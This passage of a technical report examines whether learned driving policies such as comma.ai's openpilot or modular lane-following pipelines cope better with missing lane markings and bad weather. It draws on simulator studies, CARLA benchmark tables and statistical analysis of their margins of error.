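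In that model, a vision network compresses the camera video to a vector of 1,024 numbers. A policy network combines this vector with a memory of earlier frames and outputs a path as a series of 3D points, in metres. A conventional controller then computes the steering. Chen, Tang and colleagues reconstructed the design from openpilot's public code in *Level 2 Autonomous Driving on a Single Device* (2022). They found that the model outputs five candidate paths, each with 33 points covering the next ten seconds and a confidence value, and that openpilot follows the path with the highest confidence. Having several candidates helps where drivers make different choices, such as at a fork, where the average of a left-hand and a right-hand path would lead into the barrier between them.

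### Why plain imitation drifts

Suppose the network's path points 0.2 degrees to the right of the road and nothing corrects it. At 30 metres a second, the car moves sideways at

30 × sin 0.2° ≈ 0.105 metres per second

With 0.9 metres of room on each side, as in the earlier example, the car reaches the edge of the lane in 8.6 seconds. That is close to what Hotz saw, although he gives no figure for the error.

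The network doesn't correct the error because it doesn't learn to do so from its training examples. In a thought experiment from comma.ai, a driver in a long, straight lane will most likely carry straight on, whether the car is centred or 10 centimetres off-centre. A network that predicts the most likely path will therefore output a straight path from both positions, and each new disturbance adds to the offset left by the last one.

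A simple equation shows how much correction a car needs. If e is its distance from the right line, b the sideways drift and k the strength of the correction, then

de/dt = b − k·e

Without correction (k = 0), e grows by b every second, but with correction it settles at b/k. For the drift above, the car settles 0.21 metres off its line with k = 0.5 per second and 0.52 metres off with k = 0.2. With k = 0.1 it would settle at 1.05 metres, which is outside the lane, so a policy that corrects too weakly still fails, though more slowly than one that doesn't correct at all.

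Random errors accumulate too, as geohot points out, but much more slowly than a steady bias. If each of 20 frames a second adds an independent sideways error of about one centimetre, the typical offset after n frames is √n centimetres, so it takes 8,100 frames, or nearly seven minutes, to reach 0.9 metres. In practice, he found the errors were almost always correlated. Bad weather could easily make the correlation worse, since a snowbank along one verge or dirt on one side of the lens may push the path the same way in every frame.

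Researchers had tried several fixes before comma.ai. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* groups them into artificial images, more varied recordings and training on the policy's own driving. *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017) describes recordings from cameras mounted off-centre and drives in which software disturbed the steering so that the human driver had to recover. It also describes DAgger, a method in which the policy drives and an expert then labels each situation it got into with the correct action. Each of these adds recoveries to the training data, but DAgger needs a person to label them, and letting an untrained policy drive on a public road would be dangerous.

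### The simulator and the cheaters

comma.ai built a simulator from real recordings instead. It moved the car off the driver's line with artificial disturbances, such as steering lag and wind, and warped the recorded image to match the new position. The training target was always the path that the human had driven, as seen from the new position. From 10 centimetres too far left, the correct output was now a path leading back to the right. Pomerleau had used much the same idea for ALVINN.

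The warp treated everything in the image as if it lay flat on the road, which is right for paint but wrong for anything upright. Consider a roadside post, a camera at height h, and a sideways shift of s. The base of the post moves correctly in the image. A point on the post at camera height does not move at all, because on flat ground that row of the image is the horizon, infinitely far away. The post therefore leans by

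arctan(s / h)

For a camera 1.4 metres above the ground, a shift of 10 centimetres tilts every post by 4 degrees, however far away it is, and a shift of 50 centimetres tilts it by 20. A network can work out from the tilt how far the car is off its line, without using the road.

comma.ai found that its models did rely on such distortions, and called them "cheaters". They recovered well in the simulator. On a real road no image is warped, so they always put out the path for a car already in the right place, and the car drifted as before. The general term is shortcut learning: a network relies on a feature that predicts the right answer in training but not in use. ALVINN's ditch was an earlier example.

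The solution was to limit what the policy network received. comma.ai first trained the vision network by plain imitation on unwarped images, with a penalty on the information in its output vector z. In its usual form, such a loss is

loss = path error + β · KL( q(z | I) ‖ N(0, 1) )

Here q(z | I) is the distribution of z for a given image, N(0, 1) is a standard normal distribution that is the same for every image, and β sets the size of the penalty. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the two distributions differ. For a single number with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), which is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, so that the number is pure noise and contains no information about the image. Training therefore keeps a piece of information only if it reduces the path error by more than it increases the penalty. Information about warping cannot reduce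 the error on unwarped images, so training removes it. comma.ai then froze the vision network and trained a new policy network in the simulator, which recovered on real roads as well.

The penalty needed careful tuning and limited the information only on average. According to *openpilot 0.9.0*, comma.ai replaced it in November 2022 with random noise added to the vector during training, which imposes a fixed limit of about 700 bits per frame. An uncompressed input frame in the format Chen and colleagues describe holds about 1.6 million bits.

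Like a lane model, this bottleneck passes on very little of the image, but what it keeps depends on the training data rather than on an engineer's choice. If few recordings show snow, detecting tyre ruts does little to reduce the average path error, so the vision network may discard them along with the warping. This follows from how the loss works, but confirming it would require testing the policy in snow with and without the bottleneck.

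### The July 2022 release and the learned simulators

In July 2022, comma.ai made the learned path the default and removed lane-line positions from all of openpilot's driving logic. The change affected only steering. comma.ai reported that the car entered and left bends more naturally and handled junctions, exits and merges better.

The release is of limited use as a before-and-after experiment because it also brought a driving model trained in a better simulator, new planner settings and, for some cars, a new steering controller. The reliability figures that comma.ai published with it cover the previous version, which shut down unexpectedly about once in 330 hours of use. All of those shutdowns came from technical faults, such as communication errors, so the figures don't measure lane keeping. The simulated crash that Zhang and colleagues recorded counts against the learned policy if they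 tested a version later than this release.

Comma.ai still trains openpilot's vision network to predict lane lines, road edges and the car in front as well as the path, according to *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025), the company's own account of its method. Openpilot only displays the predicted lines and edges, but learning to predict them affects which features the vision network learns. Comma.ai calls its training end-to-end, but strictly it is not, because the vision network is frozen while the policy network learns. Openpilot is therefore evidence about planning without a lane model, but it provides little evidence about networks that have never had lane labels.

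By then the simulator estimated the distance of every pixel instead of assuming a flat scene. Goff and colleagues report that faults remained. Other cars did not react, hidden areas had to be filled in, and the view became unrealistic beyond about 4 metres from the recorded position. The simulator also did not model how light behaves, which caused obvious errors at night. Schäfer adds that reflections have no proper depth. Training for recovery was therefore least realistic in darkness, and probably also on wet, reflective roads.

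comma.ai's answer was a world model, a large network that generates the next camera image from earlier images and the car's movement. During training, it also receives frames from a few seconds later in the recording, so its images and recommended path lead back to where the human driver went. *openpilot 0.10* (2025) used a world model to supply the target path. *openpilot 0.11* (2026) used one for the images too.

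Goff and colleagues compared plain imitation with training in each kind of simulator. They ran the driving tests in a third simulator, MetaDrive. The last row shows the open-loop error on 1,500 recorded segments.

| Test | Plain imitation | Depth-based simulator | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settles in the lane | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Completes a lane change | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
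| Open-loop path error | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |

Plain imitation produced the lowest open-loop error but by far the worst driving. This is strong evidence that training for recovery matters, and that models can rank in opposite orders on open-loop and closed-loop tests. Chen and colleagues' network, also trained by plain imitation, fits the same pattern. On motorway recordings, its paths averaged 2.3 metres from the human driver's at a distance of 30 to 50 metres, compared with 3.4 metres for comma.ai's original, but were about twice as jerky.

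*openpilot 0.11* argues that a policy will not learn to exploit flaws in the simulator that trains it as long as the policy is smaller than the simulator. This is plausible for obvious distortions, but the world model also makes other errors. When Goff and colleagues instructed it to move the car half a metre sideways, the generated images showed a smaller shift. Image compression had little effect on lane-line detection on average. A separate network located the lines with an error of 15.9 centimetres in the original images and 16.0 in the compressed ones. This average does not show whether compression erased faint or worn lines.

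### Openpilot on unmarked roads and in bad weather

Openpilot can drive without markings, at least in some places. Geohot reports that it could follow a dirt road in 2020. In Shanghai, Chen and colleagues saw it keep its lane on a curved ramp with no visible lines. But it could not handle two-way roads without lanes, where a person had to take over to avoid a collision. It also failed to detect traffic cones, pedestrians and bicycles, and missed vehicles at night. Their paper appeared a month before the July 2022 release. Until that release, openpilot by default used the learned path only where lines were unclear, so it was probably following the learned path on the ramp, but Chen and colleagues give no success rate for that ramp.

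A plausible explanation for the difference is that a ramp has edges on both sides and one-way traffic, so the space between the edges is the lane. On an unmarked two-way road, the car has to keep to one half of the surface, and nothing on the ground shows where that half ends.

There is much less evidence on weather. comma.ai gave no results by weather with the 2021 and 2022 changes, and there are none in Goff and colleagues' paper or the posts on versions 0.9.0, 0.10 and 0.11. Goff and colleagues report road use by 500 drivers over about two months. Openpilot steered for 48% of the distance with the policy from the depth-based simulator and 52% with the one from the world model. Both policies are learned, so the figures don't show how either compares with a lane model. Drivers may also have switched openpilot off when it rained, which would hide failures in rain.

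The remaining evidence is anecdotal. Futurism's *Bad Weather Driving* describes a user's video in which a Toyota Corolla with openpilot holds 40 miles an hour through a downpour. One successful drive doesn't show how often others failed. comma.ai warns drivers that heavy rain, snow and fog can stop its lane centring from working properly.

In September 2026, a US investigation began into a different kind of failure, collisions with stopped vehicles. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the crashes also injured 11 people. Investigators have not yet established whether openpilot was active in each case, according to TechRadar's *The NHTSA investigates Comma’s self-driving kit after a string of crashes*. Even if it was, the crashes would provide little evidence about lane lines, because openpilot 0.10 in its default mode still controlled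 speed with a conventional program that follows the car in front.

### Why missing paint may matter less

The main argument for a learned policy is that it can find the right path using kerbs, verges, other cars and tyre ruts as well as painted markings. A network can combine these clues without a programmer having to define each one.

An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose paint gives the car's sideways position with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, the verge with 20 and the car in front with 30. If the errors are independent, the best combination has a standard deviation of

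σ = 1 / √(1/5² + 1/20² + 1/30²) = 4.8 centimetres

Without paint, this rises to 16.6 centimetres, more than three times as much but still small compared with 0.9 metres of room. A planner that accepts only painted lines would have no lines to follow.

The same numbers also support the strongest objection to this argument. While paint is visible, the other two clues improve the estimate only from 5 to 4.8 centimetres, so learning to use them would reduce the training error very little. The bottleneck makes this worse, because every clue the network keeps takes up some of the 700 bits. A network trained mostly on well-marked roads could therefore depend on paint almost as much as a lane model does. The clues also tend to disappear together, since snow that covers the lines covers the kerb and verge too. Modular pipelines can use clues other than paint as well. SCARF used the colour of the road,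 and Gamerdinger and colleagues used roadside posts.

How much the network learns about verges therefore depends on how many unmarked roads are in its training data. A learned policy has an advantage here because its training targets need almost no manual labelling. Every recorded drive through snow includes the path the driver took. To train a lane detector on the same drive, someone has to decide where the hidden lane is, and Hotz complained that lane lines have no clear definition even in normal conditions. The recorded path is not always a good target, though, because a driver who follows ruts across the centre line teaches the network to do the same.

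comma.ai has plenty of recordings. In 2025 it increased its training list from about 437,000 one-minute segments to 2.24 million, from 77 countries. If, say, 0.5% of them showed snow-covered roads, that would be 187 hours of examples, far more than ALVINN's five minutes per road. But these segments would make up only 0.5% of the average loss. Even if the path error on snow were twice as large as elsewhere, the average would rise by just half a per cent, and a developer who watched only the average could easily miss it. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes this as a general problem of recorded driving, which consists mostly of a few simple behaviours and a long tail of rare events. More data helps if developers also give the rare conditions extra weight or test them separately.

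Chen and colleagues' results suggest that a learned policy can perform much worse on unfamiliar data. At 10 to 20 metres ahead, the sideways error of comma.ai's original network was 0.29 metres on California motorways but 1.04 metres on nuScenes, which covers city streets in America and Singapore. Additional training on nuScenes reduced the error only to 0.84 metres. However, nuScenes also supplied only 2 usable frames a second instead of 20, and Chen and colleagues blame the frame rate for much of the original network's poor result.

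### Causal confusion

A learned policy can also mistake an effect of the driver's actions for their cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network whose camera image includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the human driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, which matches the recordings almost perfectly. When the network drives, the light stays off because nobody has braked, so the network doesn't brake.

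Past steering can mislead a network in the same way, because on most roads the current wheel angle is close to the previous one. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* that compared two policies, identical except that one also received the car's recent positions. That policy predicted the recorded driving better (perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better), but it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had more collisions (6.5 against 3.4), although collision counts varied widely for both.

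Openpilot is exposed to this risk because its policy network uses the last two seconds of video. Chen and colleagues saw signs of the problem in their reconstruction, trained by plain imitation. When the car was turning, the model predicted more turning, and they suspected that it had learned the driver's intentions instead of the road. If the lane paint disappears in a steady bend, such a policy might do well by continuing to turn, but it would be more likely to go wrong where the bend ends.

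De Haan and colleagues propose training one network to drive with any subset of the available inputs, then finding out which inputs matter by trying different subsets or asking an expert. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ subsets, or more than a billion for n = 30. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) criticizes the method for scaling exponentially with the number of inputs. De Haan and colleagues avoid testing every subset by giving each input its own weight and adding the weights up. This takes much less computation, but it may miss inputs that matter only in combination. An image also has to be separated into inputs such as "paint" and "verge" first.

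Training in a simulator is a more practical solution for steering. There, the policy's own mistakes put the car in positions where continuing the previous steering is wrong, so past steering predicts the right action less well. But the simulator changes the car's position, not the weather. Lane paint that is visible in a recording is visible in every simulated version, and it remains an excellent guide to the path. Openpilot has learned to recover from drift, but this is weak evidence that it has learned to drive without paint. To learn that, it would need to train on scenes where the paint is missing, covered or misleading.

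Recovery training is easier with an explicit description of the road. Waymo's *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) added artificial disturbances to imitation learning, including collisions and cars leaving the road, with extra penalties for bad outcomes. Its network received a drawn top-down view of the road instead of camera images, so the car could be moved without the image warping that caused problems for comma.ai. However, the network depends on whatever produces the drawing, which can fail in snow just as a lane detector can.

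### Checking a path without a lane

A learned path doesn't come with the point counts and residuals that an engineer can check in a lane model. After openpilot ran a red light, Chen and colleagues admitted that they didn't know how to tell whether the network had failed to detect the light or had detected it and planned badly.

Openpilot does give some warning signs. Its five candidate paths may disagree, and the version that Goff and colleagues describe also estimates its own error. For each predicted value, training minimises

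|x − μ| / s + ln(2s)

where x is the recorded value, μ the prediction and s the network's estimate of its typical error. A small s is heavily penalised if the prediction is wrong, and a large s is penalised even if it is right, so on familiar roads s should come close to the real average error. If the error is usually 0.3 metres, the best value for s is 0.3. But the formula only applies to images in the training data. In a kind of snow that the network has never met, nothing forces s to increase, and the network could give a wrong path with a small estimated error.

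Developers can add external checks, such as comparing the path with the road edges that the same network predicts. Disagreement suggests an error, but agreement is weaker evidence that the path is right, because both outputs depend on the same features and can be wrong together. A separate sensor or an independently trained network would be a better check, but it would add the extra parts that a learned policy was meant to avoid. Lane models have the same problem, as the earlier tar seam example shows.

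## Direct comparisons in simulation

A simulator can send both designs along the same routes in the same weather, which is the fairest way to find out which loses the road more often. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) compared a modular pipeline with two learned policies to demonstrate the simulator it introduced. The systems are far simpler than those in today's cars, but the experiment changed the town and the weather separately, so it can show which mattered more.

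### Three systems in two towns

The pipeline already used a neural network for perception, which labelled every pixel of the camera image as road, sidewalk, lane marking, moving object or other static object. The software estimated the car's lane from the road and marking pixels, and a rule-based planner placed waypoints at a fixed distance from the right-hand edge of the road. The pipeline therefore described the lane explicitly, though more loosely than a curve fitted to painted lines would. A second network recognised intersections, where the planner switched to separate rules for turning. A conventional controller followed the waypoints at about 20 kilometres an hour.

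The first learned policy was trained by imitation. Its network took a 200 by 88 pixel camera image, the car's speed and the next direction to follow, and output steering, throttle and brake commands. It learned from about 14 hours of simulated driving, four fifths of it by an automated driver that knew the true positions of the lane and the other cars, and the rest by a person. During recording, software occasionally pushed the steering to one side for half a second to two seconds, so the data included examples of getting back on course, which plain imitation lacks.

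The other learned policy used reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from a reward. Speed and progress towards the destination raised the reward, while collisions and driving on the sidewalk or the wrong side of the road lowered it. Training lasted ten million steps, or about 12 days of driving.

All three systems received the same directions at intersections (left, right or straight on), and none had a detailed map. They trained in Town 1, which has 2.9 kilometres of road, in four kinds of weather: a clear day, a clear sunset, daytime rain and a day just after rain. The tests added Town 2, with 1.4 kilometres of road and different buildings and surface textures, and two new kinds of weather, a cloudy day and soft rain at sunset.

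The four tasks were driving straight to a destination, making one turn, navigating across town, and doing the same among other cars and pedestrians. A run succeeded if the car arrived within the time the best route would take at 10 kilometres an hour. Collisions did not end a run, and the cars could ignore traffic lights, so the success rate does not measure how safely they drove. Each cell gives the percentage of successful runs for the pipeline, imitation learning and reinforcement learning, in that order.

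| Condition | Straight | One turn | Navigation | Navigation with traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen town, seen weather | 98 / 95 / 89 | 82 / 89 / 34 | 80 / 86 / 14 | 77 / 83 / 7 |
| New town, seen weather | 92 / 97 / 74 | 61 / 59 / 12 | 24 / 40 / 3 | 24 / 38 / 2 |
| Seen town, new weather | 100 / 98 / 86 | 95 / 90 / 16 | 94 / 84 / 2 | 89 / 82 / 2 |
| New town, new weather | 50 / 80 / 68 | 50 / 48 / 20 | 47 / 44 / 6 | 44 / 42 / 4 |

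Reinforcement learning did far worse than imitation learning and the modular pipeline on every task except driving straight. The two learned policies therefore differed in performance much more than imitation learning and the pipeline did. Dosovitskiy and colleagues attribute reinforcement learning's poor results to the difficulty of tuning it and the lack of variation in its training images.

When only the weather was new, the pipeline beat imitation on all four tasks, with success rates of 89% and 82% in traffic, for example. The pipeline did better than in its training weather because the new weather happened to suit its perception network. When only the town was new, imitation led on three of the four tasks. In traffic, it kept 46% of its original success rate, compared with 31% for the pipeline. When both were new, imitation led by 80% to 50% on the straight task, but the pipeline was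 two or three percentage points ahead on the other three.

Changing the town reduced performance much more than changing the weather. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that all the systems had trained in four kinds of weather but only one town, so the difference may reflect the training data rather than the relative difficulty of weather and roads.

### A pipeline that worked or failed completely

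Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe the pipeline's performance as bimodal. The system worked well when its perception found a drivable path and failed completely when it did not, because the planner and controller then had nothing to follow. They conclude that the pipeline is in this sense more fragile than imitation learning, and attribute its worst results to systematic perception failures in complex weather in an unfamiliar town.

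The scores for a new town and new weather together fit this description. The pipeline scored 50%, 50%, 47% and 44%, so it did almost as well in traffic as on an empty straight road, whereas imitation fell from 80% to 42%. The pipeline would score this way if it nearly always succeeded in one of the two new kinds of weather and nearly always failed in the other, but this is an inference because the published scores combine the two.

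A car that drives well under cloud but fails in every shower could still be useful if it recognised the rain and stopped. Stopping for rain would not make a car safe if it failed half the time in both conditions.

Weather cannot explain all of the pipeline's failures. In the new town with familiar weather, its completion rate fell as routes involved more intersections, from 92% on straight runs to 61% on runs with one turn and 24% on navigation runs. The network that recognised intersections was trained on just 500 images. It may have failed in the new town even where lane detection still worked, in which case some of the failures had little to do with following a lane.

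### Lane departures and collisions

The success rates also don't show how the cars drove. Dosovitskiy and colleagues recorded infractions on the hardest task, navigation in traffic. The table gives the average kilometres driven between infractions (higher is better), first for the pipeline and then for imitation.

| Infraction | Seen town, seen weather | New town, seen weather | Seen town, new weather | New town, new weather |
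|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong side of the road | 10.2 / 33.4 | 0.45 / 1.12 | 16.1 / 57.3 | 0.40 / 0.78 |
| On the sidewalk | 18.3 / 12.9 | 0.46 / 0.76 | 24.2 / over 57 | 0.43 / 0.81 |
| Hit a fixed object | 10.0 / 5.38 | 0.44 / 0.40 | 16.1 / 4.05 | 0.45 / 0.28 |
| Hit a car | 16.4 / 3.26 | 0.51 / 0.59 | 20.2 / 1.86 | 0.47 / 0.44 |
| Hit a pedestrian | 18.9 / 6.35 | 1.40 / 1.88 | 20.4 / 11.2 | 1.46 / 1.41 |

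The imitation-learning model stayed in its lane better than the modular pipeline. It drove two to four times as far between incidents on the wrong side of the road in all four conditions, and farther between incidents on the sidewalk in three of them.

In the familiar town, the pipeline drove five times as far between collisions with cars as the imitation policy did in familiar weather, and eleven times as far in new weather. The pipeline had a rule that stopped the car whenever the predicted chance of an obstacle was high enough, while the imitation policy had to learn braking from recordings in which emergencies were rare. In the new town this advantage disappeared, and the imitation policy drove slightly further between collisions with cars in familiar weather.

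The first two rows are the most relevant to finding the road, and they favour imitation more clearly than the success rates do. The new town also affected these measures much more than the success rates. In familiar weather, success in traffic fell by a factor of two to three, but the distance driven between wrong-side incidents fell 23-fold for the pipeline and 30-fold for imitation.

The counting rule exaggerates some of these differences. Each infraction covers at most two seconds, so a car that spends ten seconds on the sidewalk adds five infractions. A system that loses the road and stops half on the sidewalk keeps adding infractions without covering any distance. The rule therefore penalises a system that fails completely more heavily than one that often strays briefly and recovers.

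### Unequal training and mild weather

Dosovitskiy and colleagues present the experiment as a direct, controlled comparison of the two approaches. Both systems drove the same routes in the same weather, but their training differed.

The pipeline's segmentation network learned from 2,500 labelled images, without data augmentation (artificial variation of the training images). The imitation network learned from 14 hours of driving, or about 500,000 images if the recordings had ten a second, and its developers varied the brightness, contrast and colour and added blur and noise. A labelled image contains much more information about the road than a single steering command, but augmentation directly prepares a network for changes in light, as it did for the map builder MapTR in darkness. The 30-point gap on the straight task could therefore come from the learned policy's lack of a lane model, its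 better training, or both. Retraining the segmentation network with the same augmentation would have helped separate these explanations.

The new weather, a cloudy day and soft rain at sunset, was also a mild test for systems that had trained in daytime rain. The experiment included no snow, darkness or thick fog, and it did not separately test worn or missing lane markings.

In *CIRL*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2018) trained a driving policy first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, and tested it in heavier rain. The table gives the policy's success rate on navigation.

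| Weather | Town 1 (seen) | Town 2 (new) |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudy noon | 92% | 95% |
| Cloudy sunset | 96% | 85% |
| Wet, cloudy sunset | 64% | 90% |
| Medium rain at noon | 96% | 52% |
| Hard rain at sunset | 56% | 5% |

In hard rain at sunset in the new town, Town 2, the policy failed on 19 of 20 runs. Its average navigation score there across four kinds of weather, including this one, was 58%, which could be mistaken for moderate performance in all four.

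Liang and colleagues conclude that the pipeline is more fragile in unseen environments than learned policies. But they copied the pipeline's scores from the 2017 paper rather than rerunning the pipeline, so their conclusion adds no independent evidence about pipelines. They also did not test the pipeline in hard rain.

### Sampling error

A success rate based on a few dozen runs is imprecise. If two systems succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂ in n runs each, the 95% margin on the difference between them is approximately

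1.96 · √( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n )

The paper describes 25 runs for each combination of task, town and weather set. Every percentage would then be a multiple of four, but many in the table, such as 98 and 95, are not. The table fits better with 25 runs for each kind of weather, which would give 100 runs across the four familiar kinds and 50 across the two new ones. With 50 runs, every percentage in new weather should be even. Both learned policies have only even percentages there, but the pipeline's include 95, 89 and 47, so this explanation is incomplete.

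The 30-point gap on the straight task has a margin of error of ±25 points with 25 runs and ±18 with 50. The gap exceeds both, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The pipeline's 7-point lead in new weather with traffic has a margin of ±19 or ±14, so it could easily be chance. Imitation's 16-point lead on navigation in the new town with familiar weather exceeds the margin with 100 runs (±13) but not with 25 (±25).

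Even the first of these results is less certain than its margin of error suggests. The 30-point gap is the largest of 16 comparisons between the pipeline and imitation, and the largest of many noisy differences tends to overstate the true difference. The formula for the margin also assumes that runs are independent. If the pipeline failed in every run in one kind of weather, the 50 runs provide little more information about weather in general than two would. The margin applies only to the two kinds of weather tested, not to snow or fog.

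### When a new town and new weather compound

The experiment can also show whether the two changes together did more damage than the sum of their separate effects. If the effects simply added up, the expected score would be

S(both) = S(new town) + S(new weather) − S(neither)

| Task | Pipeline, expected | Pipeline, actual | Imitation, expected | Imitation, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 94% | 50% | 100% | 80% |
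| One turn | 74% | 50% | 60% | 48% |
| Navigation | 38% | 47% | 38% | 44% |
| Navigation with traffic | 36% | 44% | 37% | 42% |

On the straight task, the pipeline finished 44 points below the expected score and imitation 20 points below. Changing only the weather or only the town did the pipeline almost no harm, with success rates of 100% and 92% respectively, but changing both halved its success rate.

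On navigation there was no such effect, and both systems did slightly better than expected. The pipeline did 9 points better, but the margin is about ±19, assuming 50 runs in new weather and 100 in familiar weather, so the difference may be chance. Both systems' scores had also already fallen so far in the new town that the weather could not lower them as much.

Liang and colleagues' results show that the effects of a new town and severe weather can compound on navigation too. Their policy scored 92% in Town 1 at cloudy noon, 95% in the new town in the same weather, and 56% in Town 1 in hard rain at sunset. If the two effects were additive, it would have scored 59% (95 + 56 − 92) with both changes, but it scored 5%. A learned policy can therefore have the same weakness that the pipeline showed on the straight task.

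### What a map changes

In the 2017 experiment, the modular pipeline had to find the road with its camera. Many later comparisons give the pipeline a detailed map, which removes most of that task.

Rosero, Gomes and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Modular Pipelines with End-to-End Learning*, start from the view that modular systems do best with high-definition maps and end-to-end systems do best without them. The CARLA leaderboards, public rankings of driving systems in the simulator, have a SENSORS track, where systems receive only sensor data, and a MAP track, where they also receive a map. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the first leaderboard as a set of 100 secret routes, so developers cannot tune their systems to them.

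Rosero's team at the University of São Paulo built a hybrid called CaRINA Agent. It has explicit modules for perception and control, but a neural network plans the path from a top-down lidar image, a projection of the stereo camera's view and a high-level command. Its results are in the table. The driving score, explained below, also counts infractions.

| Leaderboard and track | Driving score | Route completed |
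|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 1, with map | 41.56 | 86.03% |
| Leaderboard 1, sensors only | 35.36 | 85.01% |
| Leaderboard 2, sensors only | 1.23 | 9.55% |

On the first leaderboard, the entry without a map completed almost the same distance as the entry with a map but had a lower driving score. The team adjusted components for the different tracks, so the map may not account for the whole difference. The entry on the second leaderboard won the 2023 competition even though the car completed less than a tenth of the average route.

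These scores come from a hybrid system, so they don't show whether a pure pipeline or a pure learned policy needs a map more. The same group had won the first CARLA challenge with a vision-based modular system, so a pipeline without lane maps does not always perform poorly.

The map also limits what the comparison can show about weather. A modular system that drives well with a map can follow a known lane and calculate its own position, but its camera may still be unable to find the lane in snow.

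Kapse proposes choosing between architectures using twelve yes-or-no criteria covering safety, surroundings, data and deployment. Across ten published systems, including CaRINA Agent, the method's recommendations matched the developers' choices, at least in part, in seven cases. This agreement doesn't show that the chosen designs drove better than the alternatives would have.

### A modular system against older learned policies

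In a comparison published in 2026, a modular system came out ahead of learned ones, but it had a map and more sensors. Sánchez-García, Gutiérrez-Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *A ROS-Based Modular End-to-End Architecture*, ran their system on 42 CARLA routes in varied weather and compared it with their earlier pipeline and several older learned policies. Each system's driving score is the average over all routes of

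route completed (%) × infraction score

The infraction score is 1 for a clean run and falls with each offence.

| System | Design | Driving score | Route completed | Infraction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CILRS | learned, 1 camera | 23.0 | 35.5% | 0.66 |
| LBC | learned, 1 camera | 29.1 | 61.4% | 0.57 |
| AIM | learned, 3 cameras | 51.3 | 70.0% | 0.73 |
| NEAT | learned, 3 cameras | 65.1 | 79.2% | 0.82 |
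| Earlier pipeline | modular | 62.9 | 92.1% | 0.69 |
| New system | modular, learned perception | 73.9 | 78.6% | 0.91 |

The new system is, in this report's terms, a modular pipeline with learned perception. Sánchez-García and colleagues call it "modular end-to-end", but they did not train its parts together on the driving output. It gets its lane from a high-definition map and calculates its position from satellite and motion sensors. Neural networks detect other road users and traffic lights, a rule-based program decides when to stop or overtake, and a controller follows a smooth curve through the middle of the mapped lane. The learned policies had neither its map nor its lidar.

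The new system's higher score is therefore weak evidence of how well it can find an unmarked road. It scored higher mainly because it committed fewer offences, and it completed less of the route than the earlier pipeline. Sánchez-García and colleagues attribute the incomplete routes mostly to unnecessary stops, when the software misread distant traffic lights or detected nonexistent obstacles at the road's edge. These errors do not involve losing the lane, and the paper does not break the results down by weather.

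The earlier pipeline scored 62.9, and NEAT, the best of the older policies in the table, scored 65.1. Each score comes from three evaluations, with a standard deviation of nearly 2 points, so the difference may be due to chance. The pipeline completed 13 percentage points more of the route, but NEAT committed fewer offences.

In a separate test on routes in six towns, Sánchez-García and colleagues added the new parts to the earlier pipeline one after another. Smoother path planning raised the driving score from 53.8 to 59.4, new perception raised it to 62.5, and better decision rules raised it to 66.5. The largest gain came from smoothing a path whose position the system already had, so a modular system's score on such a benchmark can rise considerably without any improvement in perception.

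The infraction formula is a further reason for caution. For leaderboard version 2.1, the infraction score is

P = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼ·nⱼ)

where nⱼ is the number of offences of type j and cⱼ their weight. Sánchez-García and colleagues give this formula with weights of 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.80 for running a stop sign. One pedestrian collision would then reduce the score to 0.67 and one missed stop sign to 0.56, which makes the stop sign the worse offence. The weights make sense if the score is their product, because a pedestrian collision then halves it. The published scores may come from such a formula, so they should not be set beside scores from other papers without checking.

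Even a study that deliberately includes both designs can give them different sensors. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) uses a small-scale test bed with an imitation policy that steers from camera images and a modular system that detects obstacles with lidar. The policy learned from nearly 180,000 images, recorded over 50 laps of one room and doubled by mirroring. A change in light would put the camera policy at a disadvantage unrelated to its lack of a lane model.

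### Eight planners on one leaderboard

*Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (Atasever, Reina Corona and colleagues, 2025) tests eight planners under the rules of CARLA Leaderboard v2.1. The planners are scored the same way but receive different inputs. Three use cameras, two of these with lidar as well, while the other five get information about the road and other vehicles directly from the simulator or its map. The table gives driving scores for six of the eight. The average score covers four sets of routes, two of which also appear separately.

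| Planner | Input | Average | Town05 Long | Longest6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF++, learned | camera and lidar | 53.6 | 55.3 | 2.5 |
| TCP, learned | camera | 21.9 | 14.6 | 7.1 |
| PDM-Lite, rules | true simulator state | 72.0 | 50.7 | 64.0 |
| PlanT 2.0, imitation | true simulator state | 75.1 | 56.1 | 70.6 |
| CaRL, reinforcement learning | true simulator state | 74.4 | 73.5 | 67.9 |
| MTR+MPC, learned prediction and optimised control | map and vehicle positions | 20.4 | 9.3 | 12.1 |

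The rule-based PDM-Lite performs far better than the learned TF++, but it receives the exact position of the road and of every other vehicle, so fog or darkness cannot affect its perception. Its result shows how well a set of rules drives when perception is perfect. The comparison with TF++ is therefore mostly between perfect information and real sensor processing.

Atasever and colleagues conclude that this information helps most on long drives, where perception errors accumulate. Much of the evidence comes from one set of routes, Longest6, where TF++ completed only 4.6% of the distance. On Town05 Long, whose routes are about as long, TF++ scored higher than PDM-Lite. Without Longest6, the averages would be 70.6 for TF++ and 74.7 for PDM-Lite, so the large gap depends on one unusually bad result.

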